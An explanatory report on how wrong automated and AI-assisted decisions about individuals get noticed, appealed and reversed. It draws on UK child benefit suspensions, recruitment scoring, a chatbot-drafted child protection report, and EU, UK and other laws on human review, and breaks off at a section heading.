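# Human review and reversal of automated decisions when staff or the people affected do not know AI is involved

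## How a wrong automated decision gets corrected, and where the process breaks when AI is hidden

Human review of automated decisions means checking, and where necessary changing, decisions about individual people that software has made or shaped. Organisations use software, some of it AI, to refuse benefits, reject job applicants, deny cover for medical treatment, ban accounts and pick people out for investigation. Some of these decisions are wrong, and to correct one, somebody usually has to notice the error, ask for a review and reach a person with the power to change the outcome. Any of these steps can fail when the person affected, or the member of staff who signs the decision, does not know that software was involved.

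Sharna Vincent, who lives in the north east of England, booked a family trip to Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. On 15 October 2025 she received a letter in which HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, wrote that it had information that she had left the country and was stopping her child benefit. Vincent told the news site The Detail, in *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, that when she rang the helpline and explained that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, "they weren't interested".

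The information came from a computer match between child benefit records and Home Office flight data, which include people who book a flight but never board it. The National Audit Office found in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in 2025 after such matches and later confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000 people, as eligible. That figure may slightly overstate how many were eligible, because HMRC came to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. HMRC suspended payments as it opened each enquiry, so claimants could not object before the money stopped, and it ended the benefit of those who did not reply.

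### Decisions, support and correction

A decision about a person is automated if software determines the outcome, even if someone formally approves it. Decision-support software scores, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision, at least on paper, to a person. Which label fits depends on what that person actually does. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making in the child benefit scheme, because staff made each suspension by hand. But they did so before the claimant had sent any evidence, and after HMRC had dropped the main check that could have contradicted the match. The match therefore seems to have determined most of the suspensions, which makes them automated decisions by this definition.

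American health insurers make a similar case when they say that AI never denies care. Stacie Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so is on the opposite side from insurers. She told TechTarget, in *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, that the insurers' statement is technically true. The software approves straightforward requests and sends the rest to a clinician, so it "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", as she put it. Although this is decision support, it still affects outcomes, because a request that the software approves never reaches anyone who might refuse it.

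An appeal is a request by the person affected to have a decision reconsidered. Escalation is when a member of staff passes a case to a colleague with more authority, expertise or time. A reviewer is the member of staff who checks an automated output or decision, and an override is when the reviewer departs from what the system produced. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations in its audit toolkit *Human review* to log each override and the reasons for it. Reversal means changing the decision and undoing its effects. If a claimant's child benefit was wrongly stopped, that includes restarting the payments and paying for the missed weeks.

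### Human involvement and human intervention

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commission's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement is what a person does while the organisation is still making the decision. Human intervention is a person's review of a decision already made, at the request of the person affected. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, should see the data the system used, and should consider any new evidence the affected person sends.

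The right to human intervention depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) limits the term ADM to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The right covers only these solely automated decisions, a much narrower class than automated decisions in general. An organisation that counts an officer's click as meaningful involvement will therefore conclude that it owes the person affected no intervention. If the officer rubber-stamped the output, approving it without considering whether it was right, the organisation will see no duty under these rules to review a case that nobody has considered. Other appeal routes may remain, as they did for child benefit claimants, but the person affected has to find them.

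The ICO also holds that spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected has to initiate the review. That is sensible for an individual right, but it means the right does not help people who are unaware of the decision. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) made this objection to the automated-decision rule in the EU's earlier data protection directive, using the example of an advertising network that shows an offer only to certain people. It argues that the rule is of little help to those left out, because they probably never find out.

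The ICO's wording could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a November report, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and ADM as forthcoming.

### Who knows that AI is involved

Undisclosed AI use can leave the person affected, the staff handling the case, or both unaware that AI is involved. Including the case where everyone knows, there are four situations, and they block different routes to correcting a wrong decision.

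When staff and the person affected both know AI is involved, the decision can still be wrong, but ignorance of the AI doesn't block any route to correcting it. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University, because her job duties did not match (Powell, 2026), but the duties it cited were ones she had never had. The letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing, and said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision, according to the Toronto Star's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. If the disclaimer was accurate, the officer's check failed. Because the letter disclosed the use of AI, her lawyer could immediately focus on the suspected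 cause, and argued that the software had invented the job description.

The same department sorts hundreds of thousands of visitor and study applications a year with automated tools before an officer opens the file. Only the staff know about the sorting. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants often cannot tell whether it affected them. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says that they have no formal way to challenge the classification and that their records don't mention it. Applicants therefore cannot appeal against the software's contribution. A refused applicant can ask for reconsideration or go to the Federal Court, but argues there against the officer's written reasons, while the classification that may have influenced the officer remains hidden. Staff can still override the classification and escalate cases.

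How much the classification influences officers is disputed. The department says its tools are mostly rules-based and do not make or alter decisions. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another lawyer Jagannathan interviewed, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on an application. She argues that a high-risk flag encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Both lawyers see mainly refused and delayed cases, and no independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven outcomes.

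If the applicant knows about the software and the staff do not, the applicant can appeal, but the reviewer will look for a colleague's mistake, which weakens the appeal. Staff cannot override a score if they do not know that software produced it, and they have no reason to escalate the case to someone who understands the software. Clear examples are hard to find, and the nearest is contested. Futurism describes a medical student, Markey, who suspected that a screening tool called Cortex was marking down his applications for hospital training because of his medical leave. Only five of the 82 programmes he had applied to confirmed that they were not using Cortex, and its maker, Thalamus, denies having used an algorithm to score or rank any applicant in that year's cycle.

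A milder version of this problem occurred in the child benefit scheme, where staff knew of the match but could not see all the relevant records. HMRC stopped payments to Jessica Paine, a lecturer, over a work trip that never took place. She told The Detail that she had been in and out of the country three times that year, but when she raised those journeys with HMRC, staff said they did not have that information.

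Correction is hardest when neither the staff nor the person affected knows that a decision was automated, and this may be common in recruitment. The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The manager may well see the score without realising that it decided the outcome, and the candidate may assume that somebody read the application. After speaking with 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many of those automating recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Keystone Law, 2026). An employer in that position offers no human intervention because it does not believe it has to. The candidate sees no ground for an appeal and the manager sees no reason to escalate, so any correction has to start elsewhere in the organisation.

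### The arithmetic of correction

The steps of an appeal multiply:

**share of errors corrected in time = k × a × r × t**

- k is the share of wrongly treated people who learn that there is something to contest.
- a is the share of those people who appeal.
- r is the share of these justified appeals that reviewers uphold.
- t is the share of upheld appeals that the organisation reverses before serious harm.

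Each factor is calculated only among the people who got through the previous step, so the multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent.

The factor k is the hardest to measure, since people who never learn of an error do not appear in an organisation's files. A person can have a high chance of noticing an error without knowing anything about AI. Vincent, for example, saw her payments stop. A visa applicant who believes the reasons given for a refusal does not know there is anything to contest. General awareness of AI gives a rough hint of k. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents about different uses of AI. According to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 18% were familiar with AI in welfare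 benefit assessments.

In an invented example, an organisation issues 10,000 refusals a month, of which 1,000 are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, 500 learn that they have something to contest (k = 0.5), and 100 of those appeal (a = 0.2). Reviewers uphold 80 of the appeals (r = 0.8), and the organisation reverses 60 of those refusals in time (t = 0.75). Of the 940 errors left, 500 affect people who never found out and 400 affect people who found out but did not appeal. Reviewers wrongly reject 20 appeals, and the other 20 reversals come too late.

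| Change to the invented example | Errors corrected in time, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Reviewers uphold every justified appeal (r = 1) | 75 |
| Every reversal comes in time (t = 1) | 80 |
| Both of these (r = 1, t = 1) | 100 |
| More people learn of the error (k = 0.9) | 108 |
| Everyone who learns of the error appeals (a = 1) | 300 |

Even perfect review cannot make up for a low k or a low a, because reviewers on this route see only the cases that people bring to them. With 100 appeals, they can correct at most 100 errors, however skilled or fast they are. Raising k to 0.9 would correct more than that, even with no improvement in reviewing. The problem would not show up in the appeal statistics either. If only wrongly refused people appealed, the overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change) would be 80%, even though the organisation corrects only 6%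 of its errors in time.

The figure of 108 assumes that the other factors stay the same, and they might not. People who learn of an error only because the organisation tells them may be less inclined to appeal than those who found out for themselves, which would lower a. Extra appeals could also overwhelm the reviewers and lower r and t.

For the same reason, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that errors are rare. The National Audit Office found that HMRC saw no rise in overall child benefit complaints while it was suspending payments to thousands of eligible claimants. Phone calls from the people affected alerted HMRC to the problem.

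### Correction without an appeal

An organisation can catch wrong decisions in two ways that do not depend on k or a. It can check cases before the decision takes effect, or it can re-examine past decisions that nobody appealed, which is called an own-initiative review. In the invented example, a prior check that caught 30% of the wrong refusals would spare 300 people, five times as many as the appeal route helps, and none of them would need to know that the software existed.

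In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK after the supposed departure. This removed 12% of the matches before HMRC opened an enquiry, and those families kept receiving their money. HMRC had only temporary staff for the 2025 rollout, so it judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The check was meant to find evidence like Vincent's 30 years with one employer.

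After calls mounted and the press reported the story, HMRC trained the new staff to run a simpler version of the check on the cases it had already suspended. By mid-November 2025 it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, which HMRC put at around 40% of eligible claimants. These people did not have to prove anything, but they had already gone without the money. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstatement. The check also missed self-employed people such as Paine, because payroll records do not cover them.

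Under the ICO's draft, reviews of this kind cannot replace human intervention where a person has a right to it. They also work only if the organisation knows which decisions to re-examine. HMRC could re-examine its cases because it knew which claimants the match had flagged, but an employer that has not realised its screening software is rejecting people would not know where to look.

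## Finding out where AI is already making decisions

An organisation can start automating decisions without anyone choosing to. Sometimes ordinary software, such as a recruitment platform or case-management system, has a built-in score or ranking that staff begin to act on. The ICO noted that many suppliers of recruitment tools had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, and later found employers using them that way. The state auditor of New South Wales identified 357 AI tools in 21 of the 26 agencies it reviewed in 2025, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*. AI features in existing software are easy to overlook, and the bulletin advises agencies to check for them.

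A decision meant for a person can also become automated through habit. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a medical matching tool on claims for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool suggests a matching profile, and an official then reviews the case. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that DWP acknowledges in its risk assessment that the official's decision could become less meaningful if officials simply accept the suggestion. That could happen without any change to the software or the written procedure.

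Staff also use AI on their own initiative, by typing case details into a public chatbot and pasting the reply into a file. Purchasing records don't show this use because the organisation has bought nothing, and anyone reading the file can mistake the text for a colleague's own work.

### The recruitment study

The most detailed evidence of unnoticed automation comes from hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers tended to use automated tools early, before applicants had dealt with a person, and mainly for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduates and apprentices with short CVs. The ICO's *Key findings* describes tools that score CVs and written answers, rate applicants on behavioural games, or predict personality from speech in video interviews. In one example,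 a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 places gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates went forward. They argued that this was meaningful human involvement, but the ICO disagreed. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

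In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated decisions because the manager has rubber-stamped them.

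In the same hiring process, people can therefore decide the outcome for some applicants and software for others. An interviewer can still notice if the tool scores a weak candidate too high, but a strong candidate scored too low is rejected before reaching an interviewer. An employer can truthfully say that a person reviews applications and still be automating most of its rejections. It needs to ask whether a person reviews applications separately for each stage and each group of candidates.

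Some employers also used yes-or-no "kill questions", for example about the right to work in the UK, to filter out people they could not employ. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything. A search for hidden automation should still include these questions, because the software rejects applicants who misread one, and nobody sees their applications.

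Many employers had not fully told candidates what the software did. Many also had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, and the ICO considers these a good basis for the legal safeguards the employers lacked.

The ICO did not audit the employers or examine outcomes, so its study does not estimate how many people the tools wrongly rejected. It also does not report how many of the employers were making solely automated decisions. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, and if so, the problem is probably wider than the study suggests. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Those respondents knew they were automating, so the figure does not measure automated decisions that staff are unaware of.

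### A chatbot in a child protection report

The employers knew that they had bought scoring software, but nobody told a children's court in the Australian state of Victoria that a chatbot had partly written a report it received. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), gives the full account in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

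In about September 2023, a child protection worker at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a report on a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. Courts use these reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what kind. The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' support for the child's development.

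The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the unusual language and poor risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and notified the people affected. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision by the department or the court about the child.

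Interviews after the incident indicated that the worker's team had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer, and that the worker had shown others how to use it. The court knew less than the team did, and the lawyer had to infer from the prose that ChatGPT had been used. OVIC's account does not make clear whether the manager knew.

The department's senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year to find out how far the practice had spread. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, such as American spelling and oddly glowing descriptions of parents. The reviewers often could not tell whether a chatbot or bad practice was to blame, and sometimes disagreed with each other, so 100 could be too high. It could also be too low, because well-edited chatbot text would leave no such signs. The reviewers judged that none of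 these other cases had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk to a child, and OVIC agreed after seeing nine examples.

Computer logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, but not what they had typed or how ChatGPT had responded. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed these employees to remind them of the rules and ask for examples of "constructive and safe use", and ten replied.

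OVIC concluded that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. When the worker drafted the report, the department had no specific rules on chatbots, no training on them for ordinary staff and no technical block. In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block the tools until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached the privacy rules but called the case an isolated incident. It is unclear whether the department has kept the blocks since the order's end date.

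OVIC has since tightened its advice to the whole Victorian public sector. Its *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells organisations not to use public chatbots to formulate decisions or carry out assessments that may have consequences for people. It illustrates the danger with an invented parole report, in which a supervisor spots the chatbot's flawed reasoning and rewrites the report, whereas in the real case the manager signed.

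Staff can misuse an approved AI tool even where public chatbots are blocked. New Zealand's Department of Corrections blocks all public AI applications on its network except Microsoft Copilot, which staff must not use for reports containing personal information. The Otago Daily Times' *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'* reports that Corrections had found a small number of breaches. RNZ understood that some staff had drafted formal reports with AI, including reports for extended supervision orders, which keep high-risk offenders under supervision after their sentences. Corrections can search and export every prompt that staff type into Copilot, whereas the Victorian department could see only visits to a website. This is a good reason to give staff an approved tool, particularly as a block on the office network does not cover their own phones.

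### Starting from decisions

Listing the organisation's AI systems and asking what each one does would not uncover all hidden automation. The list would miss the chatbots that staff use privately, and the employers in the ICO's study would have listed their scoring tools as decision support. It may also miss simple software that nobody thinks of as AI. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an Australian regulatory agency that said it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically.

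It is better to start by listing every point at which the organisation refuses, stops, ranks, delays or flags someone, including early stages that staff may regard as mere sorting. For each point, the organisation takes some recent cases, mostly ones that went against the person, and traces every input to its source. For a rejected job applicant, the inputs might be a CV, a test score, a position on a dashboard and a colleague's summary. Whoever does the tracing asks who or what produced each input, and whether the outcome would have been different without it. They should also check what decided the order in which files reached staff, and whether some cases never reached staff at all. Given what happened in Victoria, they should ask the same questions about a document with a colleague's name on it as they would about a score.

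The next step is to sit with staff and watch them work, since written procedures only describe what is supposed to happen. In the red, amber and green case, the training materials would have suggested that the manager reviewed everyone. Sitting with staff is also a chance to ask whether they use chatbots. The Victorian worker used ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, and a conversation about how staff get their reports done is more likely to reveal such use than an email from the chief information officer. It is best to ask before something goes wrong, because the Victorian worker resigned, which limited what the department could learn.

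### Reading the logs

Staff may take more care when somebody is watching, so the organisation should also check the logs from ordinary working days. If the system records when staff open a file and when they enter a decision, the organisation can work out how long they spend on each case, how often they override the software and how many files they never open. It should calculate each figure separately for each score band.

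In an invented example, a recruitment tool scores 1,000 applications in a month. It recommends interviewing the green and amber candidates and rejecting the red ones, and a manager confirms or overrides each recommendation.

| Score band | Applications | Average time per application | Files never opened | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 6 minutes | 0 | 40 (40%) |
| Amber | 200 | 3 minutes | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
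| Red | 700 | 4 seconds | 665 (95%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 75 seconds | 685 (68.5%) | 162 (16%) |

The 16% override rate is weak evidence of independent judgement, because 160 of the 162 overrides turned down someone the tool had recommended and only two reversed a rejection. In the red band, managers approved 665 rejections without opening the file, which is rubber-stamping regardless of the official procedure.

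The low override rate in the red band would not prove this by itself, because careful managers would also agree with an accurate tool nearly every time. The unopened files are much stronger evidence. Managers opened 35 red files and overrode the tool in two of them. At the same rate, they would have invited another 38 people from the 665 files they never opened. That estimate is probably too high, because managers may have opened the red files that already looked promising. To get a better estimate, the organisation could give managers a random sample of red files with the scores hidden and see how many applicants they would interview.

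Logs can also make review look better than it is. A file may stay open while the manager is away, and a manager who reads every page may still defer to the score because of automation bias. Logs can also miss reviews that did happen, if staff read printouts or downloaded copies that the system does not record. Logs therefore cannot show that someone considered a case, but they can show fairly reliably that nobody did, once the organisation has ruled out unrecorded reading.

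This test does not detect chatbot use, because staff use chatbots outside the case system. To find it, the organisation has to rely on talking to staff and, if it provides an approved tool, on checking the stored prompts.

### What public registers reveal and omit

Outsiders cannot watch staff or read internal logs, so they depend on what organisations publish. The UK government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a public register of algorithmic tools, mandatory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. Tools that only score or sort cases can count, even if a person makes the final decision.

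The register grew quickly after a slow start. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that it held 125 records by April 2026, all but nine of them from 2025 or later. Tesseract's undated page, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, gives a count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The register is incomplete, although the Government Digital Service, which runs it, says that the records give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year, but these did not cover arm's-length bodies, such as executive agencies. A department will not identify a tool if it wrongly believes that the tool has little influence on decisions, which is much the same mistake that the employers in the ICO's study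 made. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

Murray also explained that the register is based on government policy, not legislation. The government enforces it partly through spending controls: a team that asks for money for a relevant tool must first commit to publishing a record. Staff who use a free chatbot, or switch on a feature in software the department already has, may never make such a request. The register is only a recommendation for councils and other public bodies outside central government, and it does not cover private employers or insurers.

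The policy also leaves out occasional use of large language models by officials, such as using Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings. The stated reason is that this involves no significant decision and no direct contact with the public. That is true of most internal meetings, but a summary of a claimant's interview could become evidence in their case. Under the policy, the context of use matters, so a department might have to publish a record for that use if it knew about it.

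Even a published record can be incomplete. DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, and an official decides on the flagged requests. Trendall found that DWP had withheld details from 17 fields of the model's record, including how it collects and shares the data, saying that publishing them could help fraudsters. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge such an exemption under freedom of information law but have no equivalent way to challenge one on the register.

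DWP's separate fairness analysis found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over to an official, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. To find this, DWP had to compare what the software flagged with what officials then decided, much as in the log test, because a description of the tool would not have shown it.

Australian agencies publish even less about automated decisions. In October 2025 the country's information commissioner searched the public statements of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. IDM reports that four disclosed that they do, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions, but people dealing with them have no easy way to tell. The commissioner found evidence of automation at two of them from other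 sources.

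## Which laws require notice, human review or correction

An organisation's duties to people affected by an automated decision depend on where they live, what the decision concerns and how much of it a person really made. Under EU and UK data protection law, the right to human intervention applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Some newer laws also cover automated tools that support human decisions, and a few require reasons or a review however the organisation reached its decision.

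The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

| Law | Whom the organisation must tell | Who can demand a human | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | The same people, if the decision relies on a contract or their consent | One month to answer a request, plus two for complex cases | Yes |
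| EU: AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | People about whom a high-risk system makes or assists decisions; workers, before use at work | Nobody, but Article 86 gives a right to an explanation | None for the explanation | Articles 14 and 26 from 2 December 2027; Article 86 uncertain until then |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Users whose posts or accounts a service restricts | Users who complain to an online platform | Reasons when the restriction starts; six months to complain | Yes |
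| EU: Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, and their representatives | The same people | Two weeks to answer a request for review | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | The same people | One month, plus two for complex cases | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
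| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Clients of federal departments | No general right, but a person must make the final decision in higher-impact cases | Notice before the decision | Yes |
| Australia: Privacy Act, Privacy Principle 1 | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Nobody | None | From 10 December 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | Consumers, including workers and job applicants, before use | Consumers who opt out or appeal, with exceptions | 45 days to answer a request for information, plus 45 | Main duties from 1 January 2027 |
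| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | People affected, at the time of use and after an adverse outcome | People with an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | 30 days for the explanation | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies: memorandum M-25-21 | No duty to notify individuals | People affected by high-impact AI, where appropriate | "Timely", with no number of days | Yes |

### The EU's general rule

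Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

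Articles 13 to 15 also require organisations to tell people that such decision-making exists and to give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. Organisations must provide some of this information when they collect the data and the rest when the person asks.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person formally make the final decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

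The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The court did not set a threshold for "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The same reasoning could apply to recruitment scores, although it is unclear how far it extends beyond credit.

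The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025 concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Showing how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but simply providing a formula is not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

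### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

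The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first dropped the change and then brought part of it back. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomed its absence from the first compromise text in March. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that by April a second text had restored an amendment to Article 22 but kept the prohibition and its three exceptions. The second text moved the looser reading of "necessary for a contract" to a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret a law.

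The June draft negotiating mandate in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still included the recital. Under that draft, a lender could automate loan decisions even if its staff could make them. If several automated methods worked equally well, the lender would have to use the least intrusive.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not mention Article 22 in its summary, so the June draft is the better guide to what governments want from Article 22. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations cannot start before then.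 Article 22 applies unchanged until the two sides agree.

If the June wording became law, it would allow more solely automated decisions, but people would keep the right to human intervention. It would not change which decisions count as solely automated.

### EU rules for particular kinds of decision

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Article 26(11) requires organisations to inform people when such a system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. An employer would therefore have to tell a job applicant about the system even if a manager had carefully considered its score. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk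 system at work.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give these supervisors the necessary training and authority.

The EU has postponed these duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, according to *ЕС забранява приложенията за разголване с помощта на изкуствен интелект*, a report by Bulgaria's public broadcaster, БНТ, on the political agreement in May. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will mostly be exempt unless their design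 changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. It does not entitle them to a new decision. Someone who relied on Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet. The Commission drafted the postponement for the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26, which does not include Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are among the postponed ones.

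The main rights in the Digital Services Act, which governs online services, depend on what happened to the user's post or account. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or its own rules must generally give the user reasons and say whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small companies must then accept complaints about the decision for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are handled, and the platform cannot decide them by software alone. These requirements apply even if a person made the original decision, so the user does not have to prove that software was responsible.

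Article 21 lets the user go to a certified dispute body outside the company. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Its decisions do not bind the platform.

The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, notes that the directive's right to human review covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make. A person must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

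Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not normally bind a private company until a member state has done so. A courier in a country that missed the deadline may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for now.

### The UK since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Most other significant decisions no longer have to fit one of three exceptions, but organisations still need a lawful basis for using the data and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

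The four safeguards require the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance treats this information as separate from a general privacy notice because it has to explain the particular decision made about that person. The organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month.

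Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to bring more decisions under the rules on solely automated decisions, or to exclude more of them.

The guidance from March 2026 is not yet final. In an August briefing, *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the firm expects in 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account where relevant and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law.

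Articles 22A to 22D already apply, so an organisation cannot wait for the code before complying. The organisation that uses the software's output to make a decision is responsible, and it cannot pass that duty to its supplier. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Canada, Australia and the United States

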